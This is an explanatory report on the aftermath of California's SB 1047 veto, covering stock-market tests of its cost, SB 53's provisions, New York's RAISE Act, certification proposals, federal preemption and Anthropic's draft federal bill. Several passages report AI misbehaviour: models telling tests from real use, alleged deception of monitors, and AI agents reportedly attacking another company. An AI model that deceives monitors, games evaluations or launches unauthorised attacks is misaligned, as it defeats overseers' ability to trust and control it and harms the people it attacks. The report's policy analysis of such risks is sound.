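Before the veto, a company's share price already reflected the expected loss from the bill, which was the probability investors gave to its becoming law multiplied by the share of the company's value it would destroy. The veto removed that expected loss, so the price should have risen by about the same amount. Alexander took the probability from prediction markets, which put the chance of passage at 33% on the day before the veto. If the law would have cost AI companies 15% of their value, the veto should therefore have raised their share prices by about 5%.

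On Monday 30 September, the first trading day after the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, roughly the same as the Nasdaq index. Alexander concluded that the veto's effect was indistinguishable from zero.

That is a fair description, but the test could not have distinguished many effects from zero, because share prices move every day for reasons nobody can identify. If the average of these four stocks typically strays from the Nasdaq by 0.8 percentage points in a day, a plausible figure for 2024, a gap would have to reach about 1.6 points to stand out clearly. With p at one third, that corresponds to a loss of about 5% of the companies' value. The four were worth roughly $9 trillion together, so the test could easily have missed a $400 billion loss. A law that cost them $10 billion would have moved their shares by less than 0.04%.

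The result also depends on whether stock investors shared the prediction markets' odds. Ball thought the veto had been obvious since Dreamforce and that too few people were trading on the prediction markets for their prices to be very informative. If investors put the bill's chance of becoming law at 10%, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect rises from 5% to 16%.

Mowshowitz replied to this objection with a second test. If the Dreamforce remarks had revealed the coming veto, shares should have risen on 17 September, but he found no substantial movement then either. This helps only slightly, because under the same assumptions, using both days together lowers the detectable loss only to about 4%. He also acknowledged that supply worries might have held down Nvidia and TSMC shares on 30 September, because a hurricane had just hit Spruce Pine, North Carolina, the source of much of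 the pure quartz used in making chips.

The choice of companies also matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and the startups that opponents said they were defending were not publicly traded. Meta, the largest American developer of open-weight models, was publicly traded but was not among the four. Alexander answered that Nvidia sells chips to startups and would have suffered with them. His argument holds for a general collapse of AI development, but Nvidia's biggest customers were huge companies, and it could have lost a few hundred small ones without investors noticing. Alphabet and Microsoft might even have gained from a law that burdened their rivals.

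Alexander repeated a claim that Uber's stock rose 35% after voters exempted it from California's gig-worker rules in 2020, to show that a state law can move a share price. The stock rose closer to 15% the day after the vote, which is still a large jump. But those rules threatened the way Uber employed all its California drivers, whereas SB 1047 would have added some costs to companies that earned most of their money elsewhere.

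The test counts against the most extreme predictions. If investors had given the bill a one-in-three chance of wrecking the AI industry, Nvidia would not have lagged behind the Nasdaq on the day the veto removed that risk. But the test cannot distinguish a harmless bill from a moderately expensive one, and share prices could not show whether the bill would have prevented a catastrophe.

### "That already was the compromise"

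Alexander also wrote that supporters had repeatedly weakened the bill, while the industry had ignored the concessions and kept predicting disaster. When Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller measures, Alexander asked whether there was "some hidden group of opponents" whom a slightly weaker bill would have won over. He thought it was up to Ball to find them. He quoted a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise", and said he was starting to respect socialists.

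Some supporters also considered wider alliances. Rob Wiblin, a host of the effective altruist podcast 80,000 Hours, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. SB 1047's sponsors already listed the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Iron Workers among its supporters. Alexander was encouraged by sympathetic articles in the socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs, although he admitted that the Jacobin writer was himself an effective altruist. He advised seeing what each possible ally offered and taking the better deal.

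Mowshowitz agreed that SB 1047 was probably the lightest bill the industry would ever get, but he disliked the idea of revenge. He would accept allies who had other concerns, and rules on issues such as deepfakes that were stricter than he thought ideal. He would not support a bill for the sake of the damage it would do, which opponents had accused supporters of doing all along.

In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball drew the opposite lesson from the same events. He called the bill "sweeping", although supporters often called it "light touch". It contained liability rules, identity checks for data centres, a new auditing industry with a regulator, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, but the public had seriously debated only the liability rules. He argued that a bill is trying to do too much if its identity checks for data centres go almost unnoticed.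 This is a better objection to the "light touch" label than most because it concerns the number of duties rather than their severity.

He proposed smaller measures instead and would have started with transparency. He said on the podcast that the dispute over SB 1047 was largely about how capable AI would become, and that the labs knew far more about this than anyone else. He thought rules that narrowed this gap would improve every later argument. He also warned his own side against celebrating a shift toward regulating how AI is used. He cited a Newsom order that, by his account, required anyone seeking a state contract to document all their uses of generative AI. He preferred to start from existing law and add to it only where experience had shown a need, as with malicious deepfakes.

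Ball and Alexander disagreed about the past as much as about strategy. Ball thought Wiener and his allies had been unwilling to change the core of the bill "until the very end", so critics had to keep repeating themselves. Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment took a position between the two in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024). They attributed part of the hostility to early provisions such as the perjury penalty, which they thought arguably unnecessary. They wanted to keep the bill's "trust but verify" approach, including the audits. They hoped the next debate would be about what reasonable care involves, since developers already owed it under ordinary law.

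Other opponents wanted to drop more of the bill. Casado called it the worst of the many AI proposals in the country because it made developers liable, which he considered a break with decades of software policy. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (2024), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, hoped the veto marked a turn from catastrophic risk towards research and practical rules. He pointed out that slowing AI also harms people, such as patients waiting for new drugs. He was less convincing when he likened the bill to penalising car makers for accidents, because American courts do hold car makers liable when a defective design causes or worsens an accident. CalChamber said it was ready to work on the safety and transparency of frontier models.

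### A test of loyalty

Kevin Frazier, a law professor on the same podcast, thought the bill's text no longer mattered to many people. He said SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" in which supporters belonged to the AI safety community and those who did not support it could expect to be less welcome there. People on social media accused the bill's opponents of wanting the end of the world and its supporters of hating innovation.

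This would explain why critics kept attacking clauses that Wiener had removed, and why supporters defended the March draft as readily as the August one. It doesn't fit Anthropic well, because the company changed its position when the text changed. It is also hard to apply to people who had settled reasons for disagreeing with the bill, such as Ball, who opposed every version but still wanted several of its parts.

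These readings lead to different expectations about later bills, which makes it possible to check them.

| Reading | Later evidence that would support it | Later evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The bill already was the compromise | A much weaker bill meets the same opposition | Former opponents accept a weaker bill |
| Smaller measures would do better | Bills on transparency, audits or whistleblowers pass with their main provisions intact | They fail, or pass only after losing most of their force |
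| A broad alliance would be stronger | Bills with union support pass over the industry's objections | Broad bills fail as well |
| Liability was the real obstacle | Opposition falls when liability goes, even if other duties stay | Companies fight disclosure just as hard |
| The bill was a test of loyalty | People judge new bills by who supports them | People change sides when the text changes |

SB 53, the transparency bill Wiener wrote next, left out SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, technology companies objected less loudly than they had in 2024 but were still quietly pushing back. The quieter opposition supports Ball and Casado's position, while the continued resistance to a much weaker bill lends some support to Alexander's. Ball's approach also had a drawback. The San Francisco Public Press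 reported in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that, after late bargaining with the industry, it was hard for employees to qualify for protection under SB 53.

The broad approach did worse in its first year. AB 1018, a bill against discrimination by automated systems in hiring, housing and finance, was the kind of use-based rule that Ball had feared and that many opponents of SB 1047 said they preferred. Its author held it back in September 2025 after the tech industry objected (Bloomberg Government, *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry*, 2025). One failure is weak evidence of what a larger alliance could do, but it suggests that bills regulating uses were no easier to pass over the companies' objections than bills regulating models.

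## What later laws kept and dropped

California's next law on frontier AI left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its claims for damages. Companies fought it less hard in California, as one would expect if liability had been the real obstacle in 2024. But Wiener had also dropped several other duties, which may explain the weaker opposition, and outside California the conflict grew.

### The report Newsom asked for

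When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to advise the state on rules for generative AI. They were Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Fei-Fei Li, who had written the most influential commentary against the bill. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Ian Klaus, one of its writers, had used the same phrase about SB 1047 after the veto.

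The group accepted that developers know more about their models than the state does, but it thought history gave good reasons for outsiders to check companies' claims. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research, and oil companies had documented climate risks internally while misrepresenting important data. The group did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but it recommended that developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models.

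Opponents of SB 1047 had called the harms it targeted hypothetical, and Newsom had faulted it for lacking an empirical analysis. Bommasani and colleagues thought the state could act before damage occurred. They counted simulations, forecasts and historical comparisons as evidence, noting that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause great harm without seeing one explode. But they wanted lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

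The evidence had also changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Models could often distinguish tests from real use, so the tests might underestimate the danger.

None of the group's eight principles called for making developers pay for harm, and the discussion of evidence mentioned insurance only as an example of a complementary policy. The report therefore gave Wiener measures that the governor's own experts had endorsed, and these did not include liability, which had caused him the most trouble. The report also supported outside checks on developers, which SB 1047 had required but the next law would not.

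### How SB 53 works

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with only two of SB 1047's less disputed parts, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. He added safety rules in July, after the report appeared, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or begins training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The law sets no minimum training cost. The total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer applies later. SB 1047 left open whether that later training counted. A company that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the first stage of training and 4 × 10^25 for the second is covered.

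Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish a safety framework, the successor to SB 1047's safety plan. The framework has to describe how the company:

- decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous;
- chooses safeguards and reviews them before releasing the model;
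- uses outsiders to assess the risks;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- manages the risks of using the model inside the company.

The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

SB 53 sets no standard for how good a company's framework has to be. A company could arguably comply by writing that it rarely uses outside assessors. It could also weaken its safeguards, as long as it published the change with a justification. The law has no counterpart to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

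A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can be part of the system card, the technical document that leading companies usually publish with a model anyway. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

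"Catastrophic risk," the successor to SB 1047's "critical harm," means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. SB 1047 had set its damage threshold at $500 million and left "mass casualties" undefined.

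Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

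A large developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers. A company with $200 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it apparently would not face a fine under this clause for failing to do so.

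SB 53 creates no new right to sue over harm a model causes. Existing law still applies, so an injured person can still sue for negligence and could use a company's failure to follow its own framework as evidence. The result is close to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, but without the liability for catastrophes that a defective plan helped to cause.

### What lawmakers cut

Several provisions were dropped in August and September 2025, in the last weeks before the final votes. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported that the changes followed talks involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener's staff would not say who had requested each change.

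The largest cut was the requirement for outside audits. Audits would not have exposed companies to new damages claims, so the cut suggests that someone in the talks objected to more than liability. The working group had recommended independent checks, but the final law requires companies only to disclose how they use outside evaluators.

Lawmakers also narrowed the requirement to report stolen model weights. The July draft required a company to report a theft that could lead to safety risks, but the final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. A report made after someone was hurt would do little to prevent that harm.

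The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The fine punishes failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework, and a company that caused 50 deaths could still owe damages under ordinary law. The San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 per life, which divides the new maximum by 50 victims, is therefore misleading. The better criticism is that $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine to a company deciding whether to delay a release.

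Whistleblower protection is also much narrower in SB 53 than in SB 1047. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who learns that the company has broken SB 53 can rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so it may not help an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

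SB 53 also dropped the right SB 1047 would have given the attorney general to demand the unredacted text of a company's framework. Under SB 53, a company can remove trade secrets from the version it publishes if it explains what kind of information is missing and why, and it must keep the full text for five years.

### Fewer opponents, with similar arguments

SB 53 drew far less public opposition than SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047. The final analysis of SB 53 by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists eight opponents, almost all of them business associations, including CalChamber and TechNet. The figures are not fully comparable, since one trade group can represent hundreds of companies and the list omits at least one group whose opposition letter the same analysis quotes. But differences in counting are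 unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Anthropic endorsed the bill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, while lobbying groups resisted it. Google took no public position. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quoted a Meta spokesperson who called the law "a positive step" after the signing. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path towards "harmonization with the federal government", according to Tech Policy Press.

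OpenAI had asked California to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. SB 53 granted part of this request. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of California's incident reporting, but the provision doesn't cover international frameworks or state requirements other than incident reports.

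The votes changed less than the lobbying did. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8 for SB 53, compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. The Senate had approved SB 53 unanimously in May, before Wiener added the safety rules. Perhaps eight or nine senators will vote against almost any law on frontier models. The milder text does seem to have won votes in the Assembly, which passed SB 53 by 57 to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047.

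Opponents made much the same arguments as they had against SB 1047. In a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Chamber of Progress called the risks speculative, the definitions vague and the paperwork a heavy burden for startups. The objection about startups was even weaker than in 2024, because the revenue threshold exempted them from the framework duty. The group also criticized a $100 million training-cost threshold that the final text did not contain. At a September hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon, a Republican, asked Wiener how lawmakers could know they would not stifle innovation. He answered, "This bill is very light touch," which was nearly what he had said about SB 1047.

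Wiener described SB 53 as a move away from liability and towards transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Opposition fell, which fits the theory that liability had been the obstacle. But SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty, compulsory audits and identity checks for cloud customers. Companies might have opposed a bill that kept these provisions and dropped only liability, but California never voted on such a bill. Newsom's situation had also changed, because he could now sign a bill based on a report he had commissioned.

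### New York moved towards California

In June 2025, New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version lawmakers passed was stricter than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, let officials read most redacted passages of safety plans, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. It also required developers to report stolen model weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The bill gave victims no new right to sue.

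Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it, largely on the model of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fine by 90%. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office does not approve models, but these developers must file a disclosure statement with it and help fund it, so it somewhat resembles the Frontier Model Division that California had abandoned.

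| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs, plus some large fine-tunes | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Plan | Published, followed and good enough to meet reasonable care | Published and followed | Published and followed |
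| Audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the attorney general could seek damages | No new liability for harm | No new liability for harm |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
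| Regulator | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board; attorney general | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had suggested that similar laws in two large states would be harder for the federal government to override. A common text also weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since a company can write one framework for both states. But New York gave up most of its stricter rules to reach that common text.

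State laws may become stricter. Terms.Law (2026), a legal commentary site, described two competing company strategies in July 2026. Anthropic was backing a stronger bill in each successive state, including an audit law in Illinois and a Massachusetts proposal to make leading developers hire independent evaluators. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, preferred "reverse federalism", in which states converge on one standard that stands in for a national law. If the Illinois and Massachusetts rules last, those states will require audits, which California dropped twice.

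### A certificate in exchange for legal protection

California also considered a design that relied on markets more than SB 1047 did. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 with the support of Fathom, a nonprofit. It would have worked in this order:

1. A private organisation proposes safety standards and a way of checking them.
2. The attorney general approves the organisation as a certifier, and can later withdraw the approval.
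3. A developer chooses a certifier, or decides to do without one.
4. If someone sues a certified developer over an injury or property damage caused by its model, the developer can use the certificate as a defence.

No company would have needed a certificate to train or release anything. Dean Ball proposed a similar scheme in April 2025, under which certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield had described the idea in 2019 as "regulatory markets" for AI. Under their proposal, the government would set goals and monitor results, while private regulators competed for clients. They hoped these regulators would learn faster than a government agency.

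The design addresses the complaint that nobody knows what reasonable care requires, because a developer could ask its certifier in advance. It also gives certifiers an incentive to be lenient. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 1% chance of having to pay $500 million in damages. If the certificate is a complete defence, the developer should be willing to spend up to $5 million to get one. If meeting a strict certifier's demands would cost $4 million and meeting a lenient one's would cost $1 million, the developer could choose the lenient one and save $3 million for the same protection.

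Stopping a lenient certifier would then depend on the attorney general noticing the problem and withdrawing the certifier's approval. This would be hard to notice because catastrophes are rare, so a poor certifier could go years without a visible failure. SB 1047 had a milder version of this problem, since developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors. But a clean audit would not have protected a developer from a lawsuit, whereas a certifier's mistake under SB 813 could have left an injured person without compensation.

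The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025, and it did not become law that year. The committee gives no reasons for such decisions, so any explanation is partly a guess. Legislators had to decide whether to weaken victims' claims before the governor's working group had reported and before anyone had shown that the certifiers would be competent. The bill also had no obvious majority, because many supporters of SB 1047 saw liability as the best incentive for care, and companies that wanted fewer rules could hope for an easier result from Congress.

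SB 813 does not fit well with the theory that liability was the obstacle. The bill would have reduced developers' existing liability if they agreed to voluntary oversight, yet it did not pass. A rule that companies can accept also needs support from people who want protection from those companies.

### Washington tries to override the states

Those who wanted a single federal standard, or none, objected to even mild state laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill.

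In December 2025, President Trump then acted without Congress and ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot override a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass such an act.

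Colorado retreated most clearly. Its 2024 law gave companies a duty of care to prevent discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in federal court, and on 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing it until the court had dealt with xAI's request for an injunction, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement, which requires businesses to notify people before using such systems in decisions on matters such as hiring, lending and housing, and to offer explanations and appeals when a decision goes against them.

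Colorado's law regulated uses of AI, as many opponents of SB 1047 had recommended. It was challenged in court and the state retreated from it, while SB 53 had so far avoided both. The Colorado law's duty of care may have made it a more attractive target. But laws that only require disclosure can also be challenged, as when xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which covers training data.

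### Campaign money

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a national framework and opposes candidates it considers hostile to AI. IAPP reported that Meta planned two committees, one of them aimed at California. Leading the Future's commitments were more than a hundred times what Facebook and Google together had spent lobbying California in the first half of 2024, though elections across the country cost far more than lobbying in one state capital.

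Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. The attack shows that a bill could provoke a large campaign without creating any new right to sue. But when Leading the Future announced its choice in November 2025, the bill still had its ban on risky releases and its $30 million fines, so the attack does not show that the industry would spend heavily against a law as mild as SB 53.

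In 2024, the main AI companies mostly differed over how strongly to oppose SB 1047. By 2026, OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding rival political organisations. In February of that year, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department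 within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government would also have to prove its case in court and that evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would have overridden some state laws.

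This draft was in some ways stronger than SB 53, because it required outside evaluation and gave officials a way to stop a release. Safety advocates were still furious. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D). He argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and feared that passing it would prevent stronger rules later.

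Whether he was right about the first point depends on which state laws the draft would have displaced. States can already seek a court order under general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, without proving that 50 deaths are imminent. A federal act that replaced those powers with a much higher standard would make a dangerous model harder to stop, but states would lose less if the act displaced only laws written for frontier AI.

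The word "imminent" is also a problem. An evaluator might find that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but not know of anyone who planned to try. The danger would be serious, but a court might not call it imminent until it was too late to keep the model from the public.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned the company's published proposals into legislative language at the request of federal policymakers, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a circulated bill is never a company's ideal, but objected that a developer should not open negotiations with terms this weak. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

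Anthropic's position had changed less than its critics suggested. In July 2024, it already wanted the state to act before harm occurred only to enforce transparency or stop an imminent catastrophe. Many safety advocates tolerated that view when models were weaker and the alternative was no law. They expected more by October 2026, when a stricter bill was before Congress and OpenAI's agents were known to have attacked another company.

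### SB 53 in its first year

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported one (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). SB 53 therefore remained the main law on frontier models in California, where most leading American developers are based. The attorney general appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December.

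The law took effect on 1 January, and the first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and that the group found no sign of the safeguards the framework required to prevent a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

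SB 1047 tried to prevent disputes over whether a company was following its safety plan by requiring the plan to be clear enough for an outsider to tell. SB 53 has no such rule. A company accused of violating an ambiguous framework can therefore argue that it complied, and the law gives it little reason to make the framework more precise.

It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face in July. Under the law, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have had to report the attack under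 this category, because Bonta alleges in his November suit, as Boone reported, that the company's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported it, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. But his complaint relies first on two older laws, probably because SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a fine. He could still use SB 53 indirectly, since violating another statute can count as an unlawful business practice.

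SB 53 also didn't give him an easy way to find out what had happened. He had to use subpoenas, and he accuses OpenAI of withholding details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. By that date, the Department of Technology must also recommend whether lawmakers should change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's law takes effect on the same day.
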